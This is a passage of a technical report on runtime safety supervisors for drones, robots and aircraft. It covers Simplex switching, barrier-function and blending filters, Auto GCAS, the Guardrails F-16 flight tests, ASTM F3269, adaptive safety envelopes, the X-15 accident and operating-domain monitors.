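*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path along a pavement. Its nominal controller was trained by reinforcement learning. The backup controller steered towards a point on the path 1 m ahead and drove at no more than 0.5 m/s. To find the states from which the backup could recover, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. Within the region they judged safe, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the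 path and took a maximum of 12.45 seconds to settle, which they used as the dwell time.

They then tested the system in simulation on a square-cornered track, with a well-trained nominal controller and with one whose training they had deliberately cut short.

| Controller | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Well trained, alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
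| Well trained, supervised | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Poorly trained, alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Poorly trained, supervised | 0.936 | 0.500 |

The supervisor kept both controllers within the 1 m limit, which neither managed alone. But both supervised robots strayed further than the 0.681 m predicted in simulation. Jäger and colleagues attribute the 0.936 m deviation to sharp turns that produced worse cases than their analysis had covered. The robots still stayed within the limit because it left enough margin above the predicted deviation to cover the error.

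Supervision also removed almost all of the learned controller's advantage on this track. Under supervision, the well-trained robot was barely faster than the backup controller alone, and it followed the path less closely. The long dwell time probably explains much of this, because the robot covers about 6 m in 12.45 seconds at 0.5 m/s, and the straights between corners were only 7.5 to 10 m long. On a gently curving track, the supervised robot drove at almost the same speed as the unsupervised one, so the supervisor seems to have intervened very little.

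### Solving for the nearest safe command

A filter based on a control barrier function avoids a full takeover by changing only the unsafe part of a command. In every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the available command u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to the barrier condition.

Here u_nom is the nominal controller's command. In the earlier example, the drone was 60 m from the fence and flying at 20 m/s, and the filter changed its commanded acceleration towards the fence from 1 m/s² to −2 m/s². If the nominal controller also commands 1.5 m/s² sideways, the filter does not change that component, so the drone slows down but still turns as commanded. A Simplex supervisor would do nothing at 60 m, but would discard both components when it switched controllers.

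Sometimes the problem has no solution. Suppose the drone is 50 m from both fences at a right-angled corner and is flying towards each at 20 m/s. Stopping at each fence requires 4 m/s² of braking in that fence's direction, which combines to 5.7 m/s², but the drone can deliver only 4 m/s² in total. If it splits its braking equally, it crosses both fences at about 11 m/s. If it brakes for one fence alone, it stops at that fence but crosses the other at 20 m/s. An optimiser that only reports "no solution" does not choose between these options.

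A filter that uses a valid envelope for both fences together would have slowed the drone earlier. But a gust or an error in the model can still push a vehicle into a state where no command meets the condition, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for that case.

### Planning a way out

A predictive filter looks for a safe path ahead instead of relying on a single fixed manoeuvre. It assumes the vehicle carries out the nominal command for one step, then searches for later commands that keep the vehicle within its limits and bring it to a backup set. If the search succeeds, the filter passes on the nominal command and stores the plan; otherwise, the vehicle follows the last stored plan. More elaborate versions also make the smallest change to the first command that allows a safe plan.

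Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a 50 kg spacecraft that must stay at least half a kilometre from another. Its thrusters produce at most 0.5 N in each direction, so it needs 100 seconds to cancel a speed of 1 m/s. Their filter therefore has to act before the spacecraft gets close, and it plans a path to an orbit that stays clear of the other craft without further thrust.

The planner does not have to succeed every time, because the vehicle can return to the stored plan. The planner can even be a neural network, as long as a separate check confirms each plan before the filter stores it. But a stored plan depends on a forecast, and it can become unsafe if another vehicle moves into its path. The search also takes computing time, and if the planner misses a safe plan that exists, the filter intervenes unnecessarily.

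### Blending two commands

Blending mixes the nominal command with the backup command and gives the backup more weight as the margin shrinks. Singletary and colleagues use this method in Guardrails, the system they flew on a modified F-16:

u = (1 − λ) · u_nom + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h)).

- h is the smallest margin that the vehicle would have if the backup controller took over now.
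- λ is the backup controller's share of the command. It is close to 0 when the margin is large and exactly 1 when the margin is gone.
- β is a positive constant that sets how close to the limit the backup begins to matter.

Suppose β is 0.1 per metre and the drone is again 60 m from the fence at 20 m/s. The backup would stop it 10 m short of the fence, so λ is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the nominal controller commands a constant speed, the drone brakes at 0.37 × 4 m/s², or about 1.5 m/s².

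The formula always gives a command, without needing an optimiser or the rate at which the margin changes with each state variable. It is safe in the model because the backup controller has full control at the edge of the envelope. But blending can change the nominal command even when it is already safe. If the nominal controller is braking at 3 m/s² in this state, which is enough, the blend still brakes at about 3.4 m/s². And if one controller steers left round a tree while the other steers right, the blend may head for the tree until the margin is nearly gone and the backup takes over.

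The table shows what three supervisors would do at 20 m/s if the nominal controller commanded a constant speed. Each row is a separate situation, and the numbers are accelerations in m/s².

| Distance to fence (m) | Simplex | Nearest safe command | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 55 | 0 | −3 | −2.4 |
| 50 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Simplex gives the nominal controller the most freedom, but overrides it completely when it intervenes. The other two are smoother because they intervene earlier. A larger β or γ delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt. For this drone, a predictive filter would act much like Simplex, since braking is the only way to stay inside the envelope. The filter would have an advantage if the drone could also turn.

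### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a switching supervisor for fighter aircraft, and its nominal controller is the pilot. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffered terrain, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

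A rough calculation shows how late the supervisor can take over. Suppose an aircraft dives at 45 degrees at 200 m/s over flat ground. If it needs one second to roll level, it loses about 140 m of height in the roll and about 300 m more in the pull-up, so the recovery must begin at least 440 m or so above the ground. Beginning earlier would be safer but could interrupt a pilot who was about to recover anyway.

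The developers based their limit on a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Under this limit, a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In this dive, the aircraft descends about 210 m in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act between 650 m and 440 m.

The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". It therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the buffers for low flying or turn the system off. Interference could undermine collision prevention, since one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

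In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds, and its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Counts of such rescues differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated but mentions the system's move to the F-35 in 2019. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. It is also undated, and part of it refers to June 2019 as a future date. Both totals may be several years old. Air Education and Training Command's photo report *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (5 May 2026) describes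 the system's continuing expansion on the F-16 but gives no newer count.

Even the lower count is strong evidence that a supervisor can rescue a real vehicle in service. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory itself estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths caused by F-16s flying into the ground.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

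Auto GCAS is meant to act rarely and briefly. Guardrails has a harder task because it lets an aircraft fly along a limit for a long time while the pilot keeps trying to exceed it. Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. A human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights in the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomous flight.

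The backup manoeuvre was a level turn of up to 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. This turns the aircraft away from a geofence and keeps it from climbing or descending through an altitude limit. Guardrails blended this turn with the pilot's commands. For load factor, the force in g that the pilot feels, it simply cut off any command outside the permitted range.

| Limit | Setting | What the pilot did | Result |
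|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but oscillated when the pilot kept pushing |
| Geofence | A straight boundary | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |

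Other tests combined the limits. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to breach the geofence, the altitude floor and the load limits, but the aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor throughout.

Combined limits leave less room than they seem to. A level turn at a bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75 degrees. Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees in one test. With a limit of 4 g, an aircraft at that angle can hold its height but has almost no load factor left to climb away from the floor.

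Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the aircraft exceeded its load limits. Their model treated the response to a load command as a simple lag that never overshoots, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated. The overshoots were small and probably harmless here, but they show that an aircraft can exceed its limits even when its commands stay within them. A margin on the commanded load would be an easy remedy.

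The oscillation had a different cause. When the pilot pushed towards the altitude limit, the margin shrank and the backup controller's share grew until the aircraft moved away. The pilot's share then grew and the cycle repeated, which is a milder form of chattering. Giving the backup more control near the limit, or choosing a more forceful manoeuvre, would reduce it. The team did neither because it wanted the pilot to keep some control, and in the altitude test λ never reached 1.

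Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest a better backup manoeuvre or a different blending function to delay the intervention. But a function that acts later leaves less time to hand over control gradually, so the handover would be less smooth.

### From a test pilot to an unmanned aircraft

Guardrails uses the same formula for commands from a person and commands from software, and its safety proof covers both under the assumptions of its model. The flights also show that the calculation works on a fast aircraft with real sensors and delays, and that the model was accurate enough for Guardrails to keep the aircraft within the altitude and geofence limits in these tests.

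Tests with a pilot on board provide less evidence about software as the nominal controller. A pilot can try hard to defeat the filter, but a learned controller can change its commands much faster and might challenge the filter in ways that no pilot would. The pilot was also a last resort and ended one test by taking over from Guardrails, which nobody on board an unmanned aircraft could do. But designers of unmanned aircraft don't have to preserve a pilot's authority, so they could let the backup controller take over more firmly and accept less oscillation.

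The simplified model leaves out wind. Suppose an aircraft flies towards a geofence at 200 m/s and turns away at a bank angle of 60 degrees. During the roughly 18 seconds it takes to become parallel to the fence, a 20 m/s wind could carry it about 370 m further than the model predicts. Wind matters even more for a small drone, which may fly no faster than 20 m/s. The altitude floor was also an imaginary line more than three miles up, where a small error does no damage. The same error could cause a crash when a drone is avoiding real terrain or buildings, which it may have to detect first.

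None of the limits in the tests covered speed, and in some tests the aircraft slowed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues propose preventing this with further limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow. A supervisor enforces only the limits its designers give it, but a test pilot may notice a danger they left out.

Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots, so tests by an independent team would add to the evidence. Fourteen tests are also too few to estimate how often such a system would fail in service.

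### What ASTM F3269 asks of a supervisor

The international standards body ASTM has an aviation standard for supervisors of this kind, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. It applies mainly to unmanned aircraft with a "complex function", meaning any hardware or software that has not gone through the usual aerospace assurance process, such as a neural network or a car-industry part whose source code is unavailable.

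The standard describes four components around the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, a recovery function serves as the backup controller, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on this edition, explain that these components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. The standard therefore moves the burden of proof for a dangerous function to parts that should be simpler, without lowering it.

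Designers must also work out the supervisor's coverage:

coverage = (states and conditions where a recovery function works) ∩ (those where a monitor works).

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must be true. Suppose a drone's monitor needs satellite positioning, and its recovery function works only in winds of up to 12 m/s. The supervisor does not cover a flight under a bridge that blocks the satellite signal, even on a calm day, or a flight in a gale, even over an open field. The standard requires designers to ensure that the aircraft uses the supervisor only within the supervisor's coverage, so the need for satellite positioning and the wind limit should become part of the aircraft's ODD.

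Within the coverage, the designer sets the bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a stricter threshold at which the recovery function takes over. The gap between the two has to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For the geofence drone at 20 m/s, a half-second delay moves the threshold from 50 m to at least 60 m from the fence.

The standard requires ("shall") designers to prevent harmful jolts when control switches from one controller to another, and to detect and handle failures of the supervisor's own components. It recommends ("should") that they prevent chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth, keep false alarms at an acceptable rate, and not use a supervisor to excuse a badly designed complex function. A drone that switched controllers every 0.4 seconds might therefore comply if no switch caused a harmful jolt.

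F3269 also requires the switch to have exactly one source of output at all times. This suits Simplex and Auto GCAS, but a blended command has two sources. Hobbs and colleagues write that the second edition makes other kinds of filter possible. A designer could presumably treat the whole filter as the recovery function, but would then have to verify all of it to the level the standard requires.

The standard sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of false alarms. Designers turn its general requirements into specific ones for their own aircraft and then verify those. Following the standard does not amount to approval by an aviation authority, and when ASTM wrote this edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. ASTM approved the edition in July 2021 to replace the 2017 one and lists it as active.

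## Can the envelope change while the vehicle is operating?

The kind of supervisor F3269 describes relies on an envelope that designers usually compute before the flight from assumed values for weight, wind and braking. Suppose the drone near the geofence weighs 4 kg and can brake with a force of 16 N, which gives the 4 m/s² deceleration of the earlier examples. If it picks up a 1 kg parcel, the same force slows it at only 3.2 m/s². Gusts that can accelerate the loaded drone towards the fence at 1 m/s² reduce that to 2.2 m/s².

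At 50 m from the fence, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s for the empty drone in still air and 14.8 m/s for the loaded drone in gusts. If the designers fix the lower limit, the empty drone flies home on a calm day about a quarter slower than it safely could. If they fix the higher limit, the loaded drone in gusts can obey it and still cross the fence at 13 m/s under full braking. A damaged motor also reduces braking, and a crane missing from the map reduces the distance available for it.

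An envelope that follows such changes helps only if the drone detects them in time. The parcel is loaded on the ground, so the envelope can account for the new weight from take-off. Wind often builds up over seconds or minutes, but a motor can fail in an instant. Suppose the drone's braking could drop from 4 to 3 m/s² at any moment and the drone would need one second to detect the drop. At 20 m/s, it would travel 20 m in that second and another 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 67 m while braking, so it would need about 87 m to stop. To be safe against this failure, it has to keep that distance even while the motor works, so adapting the envelope after the failure has no benefit.

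### Tightening and widening

Tonkens and colleagues divide changes by their effect on the true envelope. Weaker controls, stronger disturbances and new obstacles shrink it, and the opposite changes enlarge it. If the software keeps using the old envelope after the true one grows, the vehicle is safe but slower than necessary. When the true envelope shrinks, however, the old one contains states from which the vehicle can no longer stay safe.

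Some wrong estimates are likewise more dangerous than others. If the software treats the drone as still loaded after delivery, it limits the speed at 50 m to 17.9 m/s when 20 m/s would be safe. If it treats the drone as empty when the release hook has jammed, the drone may approach at 20 m/s and cross the fence at 9 m/s. It is therefore sensible to tighten the limits on weak evidence but widen them only on strong evidence, such as when both the hook sensor and the power needed to hover indicate that the parcel has gone.

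Tightening the envelope by mistake can cause harm. A car that brakes hard after falsely detecting ice may be hit from behind, and a drone that falsely detects failing motors may land on a road.

The software can also tighten the envelope correctly but too late. In the earlier example, a low battery weakened the drone's brakes, so the drone could no longer stop before the fence. Such a drone is already outside the new envelope when the software computes it.

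Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the map of safe states more accurate but cannot guarantee that the vehicle is in one of them. If the vehicle is outside the current envelope, they suggest changing its goal to the nearest state inside. Another option is to put a stricter condition on its commands, though the vehicle may be unable to meet it. A supervisor that adapts its envelope therefore needs a rule, such as full braking, for when a change leaves the vehicle outside.

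### Selecting among regions certified in advance

The fastest way to adapt is to do the hard calculations beforehand and look up the result. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path, like the one in their earlier study. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a region that works for every bend is smaller than it needs to be on a straight stretch.

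Before the robot drives, a program divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, it finds the combinations of sideways error and heading error from which the backup controller can return to the path without exceeding the limit. It follows whole sets of starting states, so the result covers every state in a set and not just a sample. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup controller. While the robot drives, the supervisor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during the longest possible recovery. It looks up the recoverable states for each of those curvature ranges and keeps only the states common to all of them. It then uses these states as the envelope in the usual Simplex check.

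If the supervisor has information that only gentle bends lie ahead, it combines fewer regions, which usually leaves more states. The robot can also have several backup controllers. The researchers used a slow one that could recover from more states and a faster one that could take over once the robot was closer to its path.

They first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations as the certificates. In each of 1,000 runs, they reversed the nominal controller's steering for three seconds. With both backup controllers available, the robot never strayed more than 0.97 m, and the supervisor intervened at an average deviation of 0.44 m. With only one of the two available, the average was 0.41 m or 0.39 m, depending on which one, so having both let the robot deviate 3 to 5 cm farther on average before the supervisor intervened.

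On the real robot, the supervisor took 0.028 ms per decision on average, out of a control period of 50 ms. The longest of 81,749 measured decisions took 4.13 ms, but this does not prove that a decision could never take longer.

The real robot also broke its limit in many of the tests. The table gives the results on circular paths with both backup controllers and deliberate faults, for different settings of how far ahead the supervisor predicted.

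| Prediction (s) | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 8 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 9 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 0 | 0.58 |

In the first simulation, predicting 0.05 s ahead was enough. The robot needed a longer prediction. The certified equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the regions were valid for the equations but too large for the robot. Jäger and colleagues found the necessary time by experiment and did not prove that it is sufficient. They then used 0.6 s for three runs on an urban track with a learned nominal controller. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run, not counting those at the start and end. The 0.6 s setting lies between one that had failed and one that had held, and three runs are little evidence that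 it is reliable.

The method also requires the robot to know its path several seconds ahead, and every bend must fall within the curvatures that the designers certified. The software estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. If it underestimates the curvature of a bend, the robot uses regions that are too large. Using many points smooths out noise but can understate a sharp bend, while using few points makes the estimate sensitive to noise and causes needless interventions. On the real robot, Jäger and colleagues used many points, accepting some risk of overly large regions to avoid needless interventions.

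### Adapting the escape manoeuvre

The envelope the software uses can also grow without any change in the vehicle or its surroundings, because it may cover only part of the true envelope. A backup-set check, for example, includes only the states from which its backup controller reaches the backup set. A controller that can hold the vehicle in that set often has to be gentle, which makes it poor at reaching the set from far away.

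*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two controllers. One brings the vehicle to the backup set, and the other, which engineers have verified, takes over inside it. The first can be much more forceful because nobody has to prove that it can keep the vehicle inside the set.

The software can also adjust the settings during flight, in the direction that makes the simulated path end deeper inside the backup set. It chooses each adjustment together with the vehicle's next command, and requires the simulated path to stay within the limits and still end in the backup set. An adjustment therefore cannot remove the escape path the vehicle relies on.

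van Wijk and colleagues simulated a drone that had to descend between two walls. With a single backup controller, the drone stopped well short of its goal. With separate controllers it got closer, and with adaptive settings it reached the goal. It stayed clear of the walls and floor in all three cases.

A poor choice of settings here makes the drone overly cautious rather than unsafe, because the verified backup controller never changes. But every simulated path depends on the same model of the drone. The proof assumes that this model is exact and that there is no wind, so it does not cover a loss of thrust that the software has not detected.

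### Repairing the part that has become wrong

If a new obstacle appears, a value function stored on a grid becomes wrong mainly in the states from which the vehicle could hit that obstacle. Tonkens and colleagues therefore start from the old function and correct it while the vehicle moves. They use two update rules:

- Shrink: h ← h + Δ · min(0, H)
- Refine: h ← min(c, h + Δ · H)

As before, c is the present margin and H is the rate at which h changes under the best command and the worst disturbance. The tests used a time step Δ of 0.1 s. The first rule can only lower h, so the set labelled safe can only shrink. The second rule can also raise h, but no higher than c.

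After a harmful change, the more cautious of their whole-grid methods caps h at the new margin and applies the first rule until h stops changing. It then applies the second rule to restore states that are safe after all. They prove that the set of states wrongly labelled safe never grows during this process, provided the surroundings don't change again. A faster method, HJ-Patch, updates only the states near the boundary that may need correction. It runs fast enough on an ordinary processor but can never widen the safe set.

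Tests on real vehicles compared software that received updates of the whole grid with the same software when it received no information about the change.

| Test | Updated during operation | Not updated |
|---|---|---|
| A block falls in front of a ground robot | The robot turned back and found another route | It hit the block |
| A small quadcopter meets an obstacle hidden behind another | Avoided it in 10 of 10 flights | Hit it in all 10 |
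| A fan blows across a narrow passage | Passed in 9 of 10 flights | Failed in all 10 |

The last column mostly shows that a vehicle cannot avoid obstacles it has no information about. A simulated ground robot that discovered obstacles as it drove provides a better comparison with other methods. The robot collided when it computed a new value function from scratch, because the computation finished too late. It also collided when it used a separate function for each obstacle, because a robot may be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both. With HJ-Patch, it stayed safe in 9 of 10 runs. In the other run, two successive updates had reached the safety filter late, which could explain the collision.

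Delay matters because the correction spreads outwards from the obstacle step by step. Until h stops changing, each update adds 0.1 s to the period for which h guarantees safety. In the hardware tests, the computer completed two to five updates a second, so the guaranteed period grew by at most half a second each second. The quadcopter needed just under two seconds to finish correcting h for the hidden obstacle. That was soon enough at its speed, but the drone at 20 m/s would travel nearly 40 m in that time.

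Before the flights, Tonkens and colleagues needed an accurate model of each vehicle, with at most four state variables, and measurements of the range of wind at different fan speeds. Cameras in the room tracked the vehicles, and the researchers simulated the sensors that would have detected the obstacles and the wind. The tests therefore show that the correction works when the information about a change is accurate. If the drone estimated the wind itself and the estimate was too low, the correction would produce an envelope that was too large.

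### Recomputing the whole envelope in every cycle

For models with up to four state variables, the solver by Weekly and Bayen can recompute the whole backward reachable tube, which contains the unsafe states, in every cycle. On a workstation graphics processor, it does this 112 times a second with three variables and 61 times a second with four. On a smaller computer built for robots, the rates are 35 and 19 times a second.

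At 112 Hz, each calculation takes about 9 ms, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 18 cm. Most of the delay would then come from detecting the change rather than computing its consequences. Calculating a new function from scratch also prevents errors in the old one from carrying over.

The speed depends on a coarse grid. The grid has 31 points for each of the four variables, so if one variable is a position along 100 m, its points are more than 3 m apart. The solver also uses less precise arithmetic to save time, which changed the label of up to 0.1% of the grid cells in the four-variable problems. Weekly and Bayen recommend treating the boundary as a thin band of uncertain states.

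The designers must supply the vehicle's equations and the largest disturbance to expect. If both are correct, a vehicle outside the tube has a safe response for the computed period, apart from grid error. If the assumed disturbance is too weak, all of the solver's 112 computations per second contain the same error.

Nobody has yet shown that a vehicle is safer with this solver. Weekly and Bayen's only test of it during operation was a simulation of six firefighting quadcopters over a 20 by 20 km area. The solver calculated which quadcopter could reach each point first in a wind that varied over time and space, and the system used this to send them to three fires. The quadcopters put out all three, and each calculation took 4 ms. Choosing which quadcopter to send is a different task from keeping one away from a wall, and Weekly and Bayen leave for future work a test in which a safety filter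 uses the recomputed tube while the disturbance changes.

### One learned function for many layouts

The calculation can also be done in advance, during training. Jang and Xiao trained a neural network that takes the robot's state and a list of nearby obstacles as input, so it can be applied to a new layout without retraining. A query takes about a millisecond on one thread of an ordinary processor.

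A network cannot train on every possible layout, but distant obstacles do not matter over a short period. Suppose a robot can move at up to 2 m/s and the calculation covers the next second. If every margin above 0.5 m counts as 0.5 m, an obstacle more than 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 m away cannot affect the result. This cap does not change which states are safe, because it never changes a margin's sign. The network therefore needs to learn only the obstacle arrangements within 2.5 m of the robot, and it can then work in an area of any size.

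The network represents obstacles as discs and accepts up to six at a time. If there are more, the software replaces pairs of discs with a larger disc that covers both. This never creates a false gap, though it may close one that the robot could have used.

In simulation, Jang and Xiao tested a car with three state variables in nine kinds of layout with at most six discs at a time. The car never collided, and the network correctly labelled 97% to nearly 100% of the safe states. One layout covered 6.5 times the training area. Each of the six other learned methods they compared either labelled unsafe states as safe or caused collisions in at least one kind of layout. Their own method failed only in more crowded layouts, where the software had to merge discs.

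They also tested a simulated drone with ten state variables, too many for a grid. Starting from states that the network labelled safe, the drone collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs. The rate was highest among dense obstacles, where the network also labelled as safe only 79% of the states that a sampling-based search had found to be safe.

The method comes with no guarantee, so these figures are the main evidence for it. Jang and Xiao give two conditions under which a function never labels an unsafe state as safe. The network's structure satisfies the first almost exactly, but training only pushes the network towards the second, and nobody has verified that it holds everywhere. The model also leaves out wind and assumes that obstacles don't move. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 1.5 m within the network's one-second time window.

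Derajić handles moving obstacles by learning a function for one obstacle at a time and combining the results. In experiments on ground and aerial robots, methods of this kind avoided collisions better than simpler geometric rules. But Jang and Xiao prove that the lowest of several separate values can still be too optimistic. The simulated ground robot collided for the same reason when it treated each obstacle separately.

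### Permissions that depend on evidence

The methods described so far recalculate which states are safe. A vehicle also needs a rule for what it may do when confidence in one of its parts, such as a position sensor, drops. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany developed conditional safety certificates for this purpose.

An ordinary certificate contains one fixed statement about a component, while a conditional certificate contains several guarantees of different strengths. Each guarantee has conditions that software can check during operation. Some conditions concern measurements, and others require a guarantee from another component. Engineers approve all the combinations in advance, and as the vehicle operates, it uses the strongest guarantee whose conditions are met.

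A certificate for the geofence drone's position sensor might contain these guarantees, which are invented for illustration. The speed limits apply when the sensor measures a distance of 50 m to the fence, and they assume that the true distance is shorter by the full position error.

| Condition | Guaranteed position error | Speed limit at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal and correction signal | At most 1 m | 19.8 m/s |
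| Satellite signal only | At most 5 m | 19.0 m/s |
| Camera only, in daylight | At most 20 m | 15.5 m/s |
| None of these | None | Land |

If the correction signal fails, the drone slows slightly and can continue its task. Under a certificate with a single guarantee of 1 m, it would have to land. The approach is also easy to review, because a person can read every permitted combination before the flight.

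The certificate cannot cover a fault for which nobody wrote a condition. If someone transmits a false satellite signal, all the conditions in the first row may appear true while the position is wrong by hundreds of metres. The certificate would then permit more than the evidence justifies, which is again a mistaken widening of the envelope. Each change to a weaker guarantee also needs a transition, since the drone may be flying faster than its new limit when the signal fails.

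A dynamic assurance case applies a similar idea to the whole argument for the vehicle's safety. Engineers normally complete this argument, called an assurance case or safety case, before the system enters service. Leahy and colleagues describe a dynamic assurance case as one that links the requirements to other information about the system that may change after deployment.

Suppose the drone's assurance case includes the claim that it can brake at 4 m/s², and flight logs begin to show only 3.5 m/s². The links in the case identify every limit that depends on this claim. The speed limit at 50 m falls from 20 to 18.7 m/s, and other limits may need a new analysis. A conditional certificate can react within a fraction of a second, but only in ways that engineers approved beforehand. A dynamic assurance case can also use evidence that builds up over many flights, such as signs of gradual wear.

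An operator could have the vehicle apply a tighter limit immediately, but apply a wider one only after a person has reviewed the evidence.

### The X-15 accident

The loss of an X-15 on 15 November 1967 is an early case of an adaptive controller reaching its limits in flight. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA flew with the US Air Force. The third of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which had worked well on earlier high-altitude flights.

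The MH-96 adapted its gain, which sets how strongly the controls respond to an error in the aircraft's motion. Control surfaces have little effect in the thin air at high altitude, so the gain has to be high there, but the same gain makes the aircraft oscillate in denser air. The controller raised its gain until it detected an oscillation starting, then lowered it, so by design it operated close to the edge of stability.

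According to NASA's accounts of the accident, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system during the climb. Near the top of the flight, at 266,000 feet (81 km), the aircraft drifted off its heading. The pilot, Michael Adams, appears to have misread an instrument that could display either of two angles, and his corrections turned the aircraft further off its heading. It entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

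The aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive. In principle, Adams could still have recovered. But the MH-96 began a rapid oscillation in pitch, and its gain did not come down as the air grew denser. The oscillation grew until the loads broke up the aircraft above 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

The adaptive controller was therefore not the sole cause, and probably not the first. The accident board attributed the loss of control to a combination of distraction, the misread instrument and possible vertigo, made worse by the electrical disturbance. The oscillation came later and seems to have removed the remaining chance of recovery. A controller that finds its limit by detecting small oscillations must be able to correct them, and the MH-96 could no longer do so in the dive. The board's two main recommendations addressed the earlier part of the accident.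 It called for a heading display for ground controllers and medical tests of X-15 pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

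## How does a vehicle notice that it is leaving its bounds, and what should it do then?

A backup controller or a tighter envelope helps only if the vehicle detects in time that it needs one. The delivery van's eight ODD statements, for example, have no effect until software compares them with the actual rain and road conditions. The vehicle then has to respond, and stopping is not always safe.

### Conditions, inputs and motion

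One kind of monitor compares outside conditions with the ODD. In the van, it would read the rain gauge, the speed and the map position, and check the eight statements every second or so. Rules this simple are fairly easy to verify, but the monitor can check only what the van can measure.

A monitor can also compare a learned component's inputs with the component's training data. If the van's camera network was trained almost entirely on sharp images, the monitor can measure the sharpness of each new image and flag a blurred one. This can reveal a dirty lens, which none of the eight statements covers. The flag is only a warning, because the network may still interpret the blurred image correctly.

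A monitor can also compare the vehicle's motion with what its model predicts. Suppose the drone near the geofence brakes fully from 20 m/s. Its model predicts a deceleration of 4 m/s², so after half a second it should be flying at 18 m/s. If it is still flying at 18.5 m/s, it is slowing at only 3 m/s². The monitor can detect this discrepancy even if nobody anticipated its cause. But it can check the brakes only while the drone is braking. After ten minutes of steady flight, the latest evidence about them is ten minutes old, so designers might have the drone brake briefly from time to time as a test.

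### Monitors for a runway camera

Dario and colleagues tested an ODD monitor and a training-data monitor on their runway-finding network. They also added a monitor that tracks the network's internal values, but did not include one that checks the aircraft's motion. They trained the network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or marked something else as a runway.

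The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation, such as whether it was within 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) of the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. It could not check the weather because the images had no weather records. The training-data monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and flagged values that were extreme for the training set. The internal monitor recorded the ranges of values in one of the network's last layers when the network found runways correctly during training, and flagged detections whose values fell outside those ranges.

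The first three columns are percentages of all test images. The last column is the network's error rate on the images each monitor accepted.

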